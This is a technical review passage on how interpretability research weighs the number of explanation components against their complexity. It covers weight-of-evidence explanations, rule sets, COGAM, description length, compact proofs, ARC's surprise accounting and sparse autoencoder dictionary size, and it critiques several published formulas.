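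In a real example from the user study's notebook, a model classified a news article by which of six sections it came from. It predicted business with a probability of 0.75.

| Step | Classes kept | Classes ruled out | Prior log odds | Weight of evidence | Resulting log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business, social media, world | Entertainment, lifestyle, technology | 0.03 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
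| 2 | Business, social media | World | 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| 3 | Business | Social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

The resulting log odds correspond to probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.87. Their product is 0.75, so the three comparisons together reproduce the model's overall confidence. They also show that in the last step, the evidence contributed less than the higher initial frequency of business articles, which a single comparison would hide.

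Sometimes there is a natural way to divide the classes, such as viral and bacterial diseases. Otherwise the algorithm picks the set U with the highest value of

woe(U against the rest of U_prev) − R(U), where R(U) ∝ | |U| − ½|U_prev| |^p

Here |U| is the number of classes in U, and R is the regulariser, a penalty that is zero when U contains exactly half of the remaining classes. With 64 classes, the possible strategies look like this:

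| Strategy | Steps | Most classes ruled out in one step | Classes compared, summed over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out all the others at once | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Halve the list each time | 6 | 32 | 126 |
| Rule out one class at a time | 63 | 1 | 2,079 |

Halving is a reasonable compromise because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. But the paper seems to reverse the trade-off when it explains the penalty. It warns that sets that are too small would give "granular explanations with many steps" and that overly large ones would give coarse explanations. U is the set of classes the algorithm keeps, so a smaller U rules out more classes at each step and makes the explanation shorter and coarser. The warning would be right if it referred to the classes ruled out. The mix-up may have begun in the 2019 pseudocode, which removes U from the remaining classes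 even though U contains the predicted class.

The slip doesn't affect which sets the algorithm picks, because the penalty is symmetric, but that symmetry is a weakness. Keeping 16 of 64 classes gets the same penalty as keeping 48, yet always keeping a quarter gets from 64 classes to one in 3 steps, while always keeping three quarters takes 12, rounding down each time. In the news example, three classes remained at the second step, so keeping one and keeping two tied because both are equally far from 1.5. The algorithm kept two, which made the explanation one step longer.

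The penalty also does not ensure that each step halves the set of classes. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues scale it to lie between 0 and 1, so the most lopsided split is penalized by only 1, while the weights of evidence in the news example ranged from 0.92 to 3.74. A lopsided split will be chosen whenever its weight of evidence is more than 1 higher than that of an even split. Raising p reduces the penalty for moderate imbalance, so the penalty for keeping 48 of 64 classes is about 0.5 if p is 1 and about 0.25 if p is 2. The 2019 version instead multiplied the squared difference by an adjustable factor, which lets a user insist on even splits.

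### Ten practitioners and two levels of detail

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the method with ten people who work with machine learning, picked at random from 41 survey respondents. Sessions averaged 1.7 hours, including a tutorial of about 40 minutes. The participants thought aloud while they answered questions about the news model, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with 53 input features, such as an article's length and tone.

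In the first part, the ten participants could look at the weights of single features or of groups the researchers had put together by hand. They had no overwhelming preference, and all of them switched between the two. One said the groups made the plot "easier to manage", and another wanted single features to know exactly which one was responsible for a prediction. People with more machine learning experience tended to rely on single features, while those who deal with customers more often answered in terms of groups. Switching required editing and re-running code, and afterwards participants most often asked for an interactive version.

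Weight of evidence is well suited to switching between groups and individual features, because a group's bar is the sum of its features' bars and the two views are always consistent. A reader can start with the groups and open only the one with the largest bar. If 53 features form ten groups of about five, the reader looks at about 15 bars instead of 53. The explainer doesn't have to choose one level of detail for every reader, but someone still has to choose the groups.

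The second part included questions such as why the model had not predicted certain classes. Seven of the ten people answered accurately using sequential explanations, and one described them as a "story of how the prediction was made". This shows that people can use the steps, but not that steps are better in general, because the researchers had chosen questions that only a sequential explanation could answer precisely. No one compared halving with other ways of dividing the classes.

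Participants also had trouble with the unit of measurement. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly, which would mislead a reader in the last step of the business example. Two gave wrong answers in the main study because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. The tutorial may have added to the confusion, since it gives log 2 as 0.30, the base-10 value, next to a table of strengths in natural logarithms.

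Ten people are enough to reveal problems like these but too few to measure how common they are. Even if they were a random sample of practitioners, seven successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and ten out of ten switching with a rate as low as 69%. The participants may also have switched more than they would at work, because researchers were present and the notebook prompted them to try both views.

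A controlled experiment in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence about how many weights people can use. Members of the public used six features to judge whether a house's price would be low, medium or high. One group saw the model's answer and the six weights for it. A second group saw the same weights without the answer, and a third saw the weights for all three price ranges, 18 in total, also without the answer. The third group made the best decisions. They followed the model's mistakes less often than the first group, but were slightly more likely to reject its correct answers. Tripling the number of weights apparently didn't make decisions worse, probably because the extra weights concerned alternatives that people had to consider anyway.

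### A price for rules and a price for conditions

Halving the classes balances the number of steps against their size without specifying how much complexity one more step is worth. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) penalize the number of components and their complexity separately. Their models are sets of independent rules, such as "if a patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, then lung cancer". Each rule is a component, and its complexity is its number of conditions. The rules are the model, so any simplification reduces accuracy instead of faithfulness. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) later used small collections of such rule sets to explain other models, with each set covering one region of the inputs.

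The learning procedure maximises a weighted sum of seven scores. Two of them concern the size of the explanation:

f₁ = |S| − number of rules

f₂ = L_max × |S| − total number of conditions in all rules

|S| is the number of candidate condition sets and L_max is the length of the longest candidate rule. They are constants that keep the scores from going negative. The other five scores reward accurate rules that overlap little and cover every class.

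If the two scores have weights λ₁ and λ₂, a new rule with L conditions adds λ₁ + λ₂L to the penalty, while one more condition in an existing rule adds λ₂. A new rule therefore adds as much as L + λ₁/λ₂ more conditions in existing rules. If λ₁/λ₂ is 2, a new rule with three conditions adds as much as five more conditions in existing rules. Three rules with three conditions each have a penalty of 3λ₁ + 9λ₂, while one rule with nine conditions has a penalty of λ₁ + 9λ₂. For a given number of conditions, the penalty is always lower with fewer, longer rules. The score for coverage counteracts this, because a rule with nine conditions usually fits few cases and so adds little to that score.

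A rule's tenth condition also adds as much to its measured complexity as the second. Equal weighting would be a poor assumption for interactions, where people reach their limit at around four variables, but it is more plausible for conditions joined by "and", which a reader can check one by one.

However, Lakkaraju and colleagues based the trade-off between the number of rules and their length on predictive performance, not on readers. They chose the weights that gave the best predictions on held-out data, as long as the result had at most 15 rules, with an average of at most 10 conditions, and met limits on overlap and coverage. In *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification*, Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2016) let users state in advance what size and shape of rule set they would like.

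On records of about 150,000 patients, the method produced 12 rules with an average of 3.17 conditions each, or about 38 conditions in total. Without f₁ and f₂, it produced 14 rules with an average of 6.88 conditions each, or about 96 in total. Including f₁ and f₂ therefore removed only two rules but more than half of the conditions. It also lowered predictive performance from 63.6 to 61.2, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Lakkaraju and colleagues dropped f₁ and f₂ together, so we can't tell what each did alone.

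In their user study, 47 students saw either this set of rules or a decision list from another method. A decision list connects its rules with "else if", so each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. Students who saw the set described a disease correctly 81% of the time, compared with 17% for the list, and took 113 seconds instead of 397. They also got 97% of the true-or-false questions right, compared with 82%.

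The list had 11 rules, almost the same number as the set. Its rules averaged 8.46 conditions, counting the conditions of all earlier rules in each rule's length. If the rules were about equally long, each had only about 1.4 conditions of its own, and the whole list had about 16, less than half as many as the set. Yet people found the list much harder to use. The study is good evidence that dependence between components can matter more than their number or length, but it doesn't support any particular way of weighing number against length.

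### A price for curves and bars

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, did take their exchange rate from readers. They start from a generalized additive model, with its one curve per feature, and can keep each curve, simplify it to a straight line, or leave it out. A straight line can appear in a graph of its own or as one bar in a shared chart. Their measure of the total load counts visual chunks:

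load ∝ segments of curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

A curve with three peaks or troughs has four segments. A program fits models with many combinations of curves, lines and omitted features, and the designer picks one based on its load and accuracy. On two of the four datasets tested, some mixtures were as accurate as the full set of curves and had a load as low as a simple linear model's. On another, replacing several straight lines with a few curves brought the load below the linear model's at similar accuracy. In those cases, the simpler-looking explanation was not on the frontier.

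To find α and β, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as they studied and memorised one of 27 explanations. The explanations had 4, 8 or 12 features and different proportions of curves. They fitted the logarithm of the reading time to the number of chunks of each kind.

| Part of the explanation | Increase in log reading time | Relative to one curve segment | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|
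| One segment of a curve | 0.039 | 1 | 1 |
| One straight-line graph | 0.071 | 1.82 | α = 1.83 |
| One bar | 0.048 | 1.23 | β = 0.686 |

The published β doesn't fit the reading times. It is close to 0.048 divided by 0.071, so it seems to compare a bar with a straight-line graph, whereas α compares a straight-line graph with a curve segment. The curves in the study had about 3.4 segments on average, so by the reading times, one curve takes as long to read as 2.8 bars. The published β treats it as equivalent to five bars, which makes explanations with many bars look better than they should.

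A more serious problem with the calibration is that the number of segments in the study rose almost in step with the number of curves, which makes it hard to separate the effect of adding a curve from the effect of making one more complicated. The original regression included both, with coefficients of 0.385 for each curve and −0.073 for each segment. Taken literally, the negative coefficient means that people read a curve faster when it has more turns. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people process several segments as a batch, but the correlation between the two counts could easily produce a negative coefficient by itself. The people who rated single curves for Kruschel and colleagues tended to report more effort for curves with more turns.

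The main study compared three explanations of house prices: a linear model shown as bars, a full set of curves, and a mixture chosen to be about as accurate as the curves and about as easy to read as the bars. Of the 1,858 people who started, 398 passed the graph-reading test, so the results apply to people who are unusually good with charts. They read the mixture as quickly as the bars and remembered it equally well. They read the curves more slowly and remembered them less well. Ratings of mental effort didn't differ. The paper contradicts itself about which explanation people found hardest to understand, naming the curves in the statistical result but the bars in the surrounding text.

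The order reversed when people could see the explanation and had to work out how changing one feature would change the price. They were most accurate with the curves, less accurate with the mixture, and least accurate with the bars. They could read both values off a curve and compare them, but with a bar they had to multiply. An exchange rate based on memorisation time therefore penalises curves for detail that people found useful when they could see it.

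## Measuring number and complexity in bits

To balance the number of components against their complexity, a designer has to decide how much weight to give each. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose their weights for predictive performance, and Abdul and colleagues derived theirs from reading times. Under the minimum description length principle, the weights come from an agreed code. The designer writes the whole explanation in that code and counts the bits, which measures components, connections and mistakes in the same unit.

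### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender wants to transmit some data to a receiver who knows the code. The sender can first describe a rule that roughly fits the data, then list the corrections the receiver needs to recover the data exactly. This is a two-part code, and the principle is to prefer the rule that makes the total shortest:

total bits = bits for the rule + bits for the data, given the rule

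A function that equals eight-bit parity except on three inputs has 256 outputs, so sending them one by one takes 256 bits. The sender could instead describe seven XOR gates, using 4 bits for the number of gates and 4 bits for the truth table they share. Each gate also needs 4 bits for each of its two inputs, which come from the eight original bits or from earlier gates, so the gates take 64 bits in total. The exceptions take 8 bits for their number and 8 bits each, or 32 bits, which brings the total to 96 bits.

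In this code, each additional gate adds 8 bits, and so does each additional exception. An extra gate therefore shortens the total description only if it removes at least two exceptions. Whoever chooses the code sets this rate indirectly. For example, if the receiver already had a short name for parity, the rule would take only a few bits.

### Wiring, components and the reader's share

Gauderis and colleagues apply the principle to networks, treating the explanation as the rule and the network's behaviour as the data. Because a network's weights are fully known, they can set a minimum level of faithfulness instead of minimising the total. A statistician fitting a rule to measurements, by contrast, can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a wrong rule or from noise.

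They split the length of an explanation into three parts:

length = L(D) + sum of L(component) + L(interpretation)

D is the wiring diagram, with a box for each component and a wire for each connection. The sum runs over distinct components, so a gate used seven times adds its table only once. The wiring and the components together make up the representation complexity, which depends only on the network and the code. The interpretation complexity is how hard it is to relate the components to concepts a person already has, so it varies from person to person.

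Splitting a component usually makes the wiring longer and the components shorter. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion tells us when a split that shortens the representation also shortens the whole explanation, or at least doesn't lengthen it. This happens if and only if

fall in representation complexity ≥ rise in interpretation complexity

For example, a split that saves 80 bits of representation isn't worth making if the new components take 100 more bits to relate to what the reader knows.

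The criterion is always true because it only rearranges the definition of the total. Applying it requires the interpretation complexity, which nobody knows how to measure. The total is also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so lowering the total doesn't guarantee that the shortest explanation gets shorter.

Gauderis and colleagues suggest avoiding the measurement problem by using a code that gives shorter descriptions to exactly those representations that people find easier to interpret. With such a code, compressing the representation can never raise the interpretation complexity, and the criterion always holds. But building the code requires already knowing which of two decompositions a person would find easier to interpret, which is what the measure was meant to determine. In practice, researchers have to guess, for instance by favouring components that are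 sparse or have few dimensions.

Bits are also a doubtful measure of how much readers can hold in mind, since Miller found that memory depends much more on the number of chunks than on how many bits each chunk contains.

### Animals and colours

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate representation complexity with a small linear classifier. It takes 64 input features, in bundles of 8, 24 and 32, and produces four scores, for two animals and two colours. They compare three ways of dividing it:

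- A single box holds all 4 × 64 = 256 weights.
- The entangled split has a box that turns the first two bundles into four numbers. An animal box reads those four numbers, and a colour box reads them together with the third bundle. The three boxes have 128, 8 and 72 weights.
- The refined split removes the wire that carries the four numbers to the colour box, which then needs only 64 weights.

Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. The last two columns of the table show what happens if boxes and wires take more bits.

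| Division | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total at 16 bits per box or wire | Total at 60 bits | Total at 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | 256 | 3 | 2,096 | 2,228 | 2,348 |
| Entangled split | 208 | 10 | 1,824 | 2,264 | 2,664 |
| Refined split | 200 | 9 | 1,744 | 2,140 | 2,500 |

At 16 bits per box or wire, each division is shorter than the one above it. The direction of this inequality depends on the constants, although Gauderis and colleagues, who call their code naive, say the exact constants matter less than the direction. Above about 55 bits, the single box is shorter than the entangled split, and above about 75 bits it is shorter than the refined split too. So the best granularity for the same classifier depends on the code.

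When the overhead per component is between 55 and 75 bits, the refined split is the shortest of the three explanations, but a step-by-step search might never reach it. If the search starts from the single box and tries the entangled split first, it would reject the entangled split and might stop there.

It is also unrealistic to assign a fixed number of bits to each wire regardless of how many components there are. Naming the two ends of a wire takes about 7 bits if there are ten components to choose from, and about 40 bits if there are a million. A very fine explanation therefore has more connections and needs more bits to describe each one.

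The refined split computes the same function as the entangled one only if the four intermediate numbers contribute nothing to the colour scores. The simplest such case is when the colour box's eight weights on those numbers are zero. If the numbers do contribute, removing the wire changes the function, and some of the 80 bits are saved by making the explanation less faithful. Similarly, the single box can match the entangled split only if its animal scores do not depend on the third bundle.

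If all three divisions compute the same function, half of the single box's 256 weights must be zero, and the original code uses 8 bits for each of those zeros. A better code could use one bit per weight to mark which ones are zero, then encode only the other 128 at 8 bits each. The single box would then take 48 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,328 bits, which is less than either split takes in the original code.

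The original code also allows a shorter division. Because the classifier is linear, the box that produces the four numbers and the animal box can merge into one box with 64 weights instead of 136. This leaves one box for animals and one for colours, with 128 weights and a total of seven boxes and wires, which take 1,136 bits. This division has fewer components than the refined split and is shorter however many bits each wire takes. But it hides the four intermediate numbers, so it would be a worse explanation for someone who wanted to know how the original network reached its answer.

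### Would a shorter description be easier to understand?

Gauderis and colleagues give two reasons to expect compression to produce explanations people can use. One is compositional sparsity, the result that any efficiently computable function can be split into a polynomial number of pieces that each depend on only a few variables.

A polynomial number of components can still be far too many for a person to read. The network's own arithmetic is already a sparse decomposition of this kind, since each addition or multiplication takes two numbers and there are only as many operations as it takes to run the network. Nobody would accept a list of those operations as an explanation, so the existence of a sparse decomposition is little evidence that there is one a person could read.

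The other reason is a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, the conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its world. The intuition is that a network does well at a task by exploiting regularities in it, and that people use many of the same regularities to think about the task. Compression that keeps only the important behaviour should then leave something people recognise.

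This is plausible for many tasks, but a short description can still be hard to understand. A compressed text file is shorter than the original and much harder to read. A cryptographic hash function has a short program, yet its outputs look random even to someone who knows the program. Gauderis and colleagues note that their formal results don't depend on the conjecture. They also acknowledge that standard description length assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor model of human readers. Under a code that writes out every row, a table for the parity of four bits and a table that copies the first bit both take 16 bits, but a reader has to consider four variables together to understand the parity table and only one to understand the other.

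In their scheme for rating interpretability methods, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give full credit for simplicity to methods that measure the length of a description or of the shortest program, and partial credit to those that only count entities. But they consider it an open question how to measure simplicity in interpretability. Of the four methods they assess, they find compact proofs especially promising.

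### Proof length and tightness

A compact proof turns an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its accuracy. This method measures the computation needed to check the proof and the tightness of the bound (how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy) instead of bits. A good explanation should give a tighter bound with the same computation, or an equally tight bound with less computation.

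In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. They devised 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows averages over all the networks for five of these strategies.

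| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The cubic proof uses the way the attention head mixes the numbers it reads to show that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated ones. Checking this proof takes about four million times less computation, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes another 16 times less computation but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points, because it bounds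 more parts of the network separately.

Treating parts separately loses accuracy because the prover has to assume the worst about each one. Suppose one component outputs 10 when a switch is off and 0 when it is on, while another does the reverse. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0, even though the switch can't be on and off at once. The "mean+diff" trick moves the part of one component that depends on the shared switch into the other before taking the minimums, which gives the correct answer of 10 here. In the networks, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. Where one divides a computation can therefore matter as much as the number of parts.

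Finer division could also make a proof's guarantee worthless. In the matrix that determines how much attention each number receives, one pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. Approximating the matrix by that pattern alone causes only a small error. But the matrix is a product of smaller ones, and when Gross and colleagues approximated three of those separately, they had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. This made their bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

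Gross and colleagues measure how much an explanation leaves open by counting its unexplained dimensions, the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of 64 possible outputs on each input, while the sub-cubic proofs leave a few thousand. The network has only 8,320 weights, so these explanations are far smaller than a table of its behaviour but not much smaller than the network. Gross and colleagues also report that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights.

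Compact proofs can still help to choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used them on networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of two conflicting explanations that earlier researchers had published. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation might be wrong or the proof's bound might be too loose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's favourable view of compact proofs isn't independent evidence, since Jaburi worked on this study.

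Writing a proof by hand for each network is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of features to reconstruct several layers. The simplest version of the proof assumes that only one feature matters at each neuron and counts the effects of all the others as error. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total input from features at a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, but further increases came with a greater loss. Even with the penalty, the errors are too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model.

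### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. It argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that a proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts, even when there is no reason to expect one. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which assume that parts have no special relationship unless someone has pointed one out. For the largest-of-four networks, these gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But a relationship nobody has noticed can overturn their conclusions.

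To judge such explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts how many things had to work out a certain way for the explanation to hold. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation. Both are measured in bits, as in a two-part code but not in compact proofs.

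ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. A final OR gate joins its top and bottom halves, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
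| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more. But that pattern and the pattern of AND and OR gates together show that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. As with the animal classifier, a search that kept only clear improvements would have missed the best explanation.

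The circuit also shows how surprise accounting differs from looking for the shortest description. The shortest description of the circuit's behaviour is "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why. The 23 bits include one for every place where the pattern could have failed, so they don't measure how much there is to read. Someone who knows how negation works can grasp the explanation in one sentence.

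One advantage of surprise accounting is that it shows when to stop looking for explanations. If the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection used to produce the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For this circuit, ARC knew the answer because it had built the bottom half by copying and negating the top.

Among trained networks, the method has so far worked only on tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one that has 10 weights and takes a list of two numbers, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checked each region. The resulting explanation had a surprise of about 40 bits and correctly predicted an error rate of around 1 in 13,000. ARC considers this network fully understood.

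That approach splits the network's behaviour into many very simple pieces, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's depth. In a much deeper network, checking them all would add far more bits of surprise than there are in the weights. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, where it used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every piece separately. It put a lot of effort into a network with 432 weights but didn't fully understand it.

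In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. Some of them compute the maximum of the list with one number left out. ARC then built a network by hand that does this for every position in a list of ten. It reached 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. The handmade network needs 22 hidden neurons, so in this case the design that is easier to understand has more components. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade design.

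ARC now concentrates on the more practical test of whether reasoning from the weights can predict a network's average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC reports that this works for wide networks with random weights, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, which have structure that random ones lack. One idea for extending it is to find a compressed description of the trained weights and treat whatever the description leaves out as random.

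Researchers may not be able to find such descriptions for large networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says that good explanations of network behaviour very likely exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

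## Choosing how many features a sparse dictionary should have

Description length also bears on how large to make the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has to be fixed before training. Researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. They report that a small set of features gives a coarse view of the network that is easier to understand, while a large set reveals subtler properties.

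### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The researchers turned to features because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron, for example, was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks but left open how far the result applies to real ones.

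Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features as directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero gives the right answer. If the first two are active together, each with a value of 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half their true value. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

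Neurons that respond to several features don't prove that a network uses superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network could give every feature a direction perpendicular to all the others and still have such neurons, if the directions don't line up with the neurons.

An SAE looks for the feature directions using only the activations. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

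f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, and f lists how active each of the D features in the dictionary is. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

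loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures faithfulness to the activations. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets how heavily. Researchers usually want to keep L0, the number of features active on an input, low. But a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of feature activations instead. Some newer designs drop the penalty. TopK keeps only the K most active features on each input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of K per input over a batch.

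Every component of an SAE has the same simple form, a single direction with a number for how active it is, so the remaining trade-off is between the number of components active on one input, L0, and the total number of components, D.

### Why sparsity alone leads to memorised examples

The number of features, D, doesn't appear in the loss. A dictionary with a separate feature for every activation the network can produce would have zero error and an L0 of 1, the lowest possible. Its penalty on the sum of feature activations would also be the lowest possible for a perfect reconstruction. If every direction has length 1 and the constant is zero, this sum is the length of a path from the origin to x along the active features, and the memorised feature takes the shortest path, a straight line. Like the 128 parity detectors, this dictionary only restates a table.

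Real dictionaries are too small to memorise everything, but a wider one can still have a better loss without having found any finer structure in the data. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Aleksandar Makelov and others that used data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary for this data has two features, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7.

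### A price for each active feature

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, put L0 and D on one scale by treating the SAE as a two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active features for each token (a word or piece of a word). For each active feature, the receiver needs to know which one it is and how active it is. Picking one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits, and stating its activation takes B bits, where B depends on the rounding. This gives

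bits per token ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

It is an upper bound because a better code could give common features shorter names. The table applies it, using 7 bits per activation, to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. The last row is the memorising dictionary, which has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257.

| What the sender transmits | Numbers per token | Bits per number | Bits per token |
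|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | 7 | 5,376 |
| Active features of an SAE with D = 25,000 | 65 | 7 + 14.6 | 1,405 |
| One entry of the memorising dictionary | 1 | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies 7 by 1,999, whereas its formula adds them. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, though, because it explains only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing beyond rounding.

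The bound also shows how far L0 must fall to offset an increase in D. Doubling D adds one bit to the code that identifies each active feature, or 65 bits per token in this example. To offset those bits at the same reconstruction error, L0 has to fall by about 4.4%, from 65 to 62. A designer who rewarded sparsity alone would accept the doubling for any fall in L0.

These figures leave out the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues drop it because its length is fixed while the data can grow without limit. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers take 134 million bits, so with the dictionary included, the SAE description becomes shorter than the raw activations only after about 34,000 tokens, which is very little text by the standards of SAE training. But the number of entries in the memorising dictionary is 602 digits long, and no realistic amount of data would make up for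 that length. The formula also ignores the work a person must do to find out what each of the SAE's 25,000 features means.

The shortest code for the activations doesn't explain anything about them. The sender can transmit the text itself at about 16 bits per token, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can then compute every activation exactly.

### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different values of D and L0 but the same reconstruction error on test images, rounded the activations to about 5 bits, and calculated each SAE's description length.

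Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had long descriptions because so many activations had to be encoded. Their features were either small fragments that could belong to many digits or dense patterns. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because identifying each active feature took more bits. Their features resembled complete digits from the training set. A dictionary between these extremes had the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

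This is encouraging, since a person might describe a digit by its strokes. But the researchers relied on their own inspection of a sample of features from one simple dataset, and they didn't test whether strokes were more useful to readers than fragments. They also had to train many SAEs to find the best one, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that SAEs with equal reconstruction error and equal L0 can preserve different information. On GPT-2 small, Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs with 16,384 features each and nearly the same L0 and error. One SAE in each pair had an extra training term that protects simple predictions made from the activations, and it distorted those predictions about 11% less than the other.

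### Feature splitting

Increasing D often splits a broad feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. That split is informative, but they also found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts, which Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a waste of dictionary space.

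Description length gives a rule for telling the two apart. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An unsplit dictionary has one feature for each. A split dictionary has three: A without B, B without A, and both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the features are simply on or off, sending the state of one that is on with probability p takes on average

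H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| A and B occur together on | L0, unsplit | L0, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so a designer who considered only sparsity would always split. But splitting shortens the description only in the second case, where the combination is common enough to justify its own feature. With these frequencies, A and B need to occur together on only about 2.5% of inputs for splitting to shorten the description, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

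The difference arises because the code sends each feature separately. A code that described A and B jointly would take 0.68 bits in the second case with either dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such codes because they want each feature to be understandable on its own, a requirement they call independent additivity.

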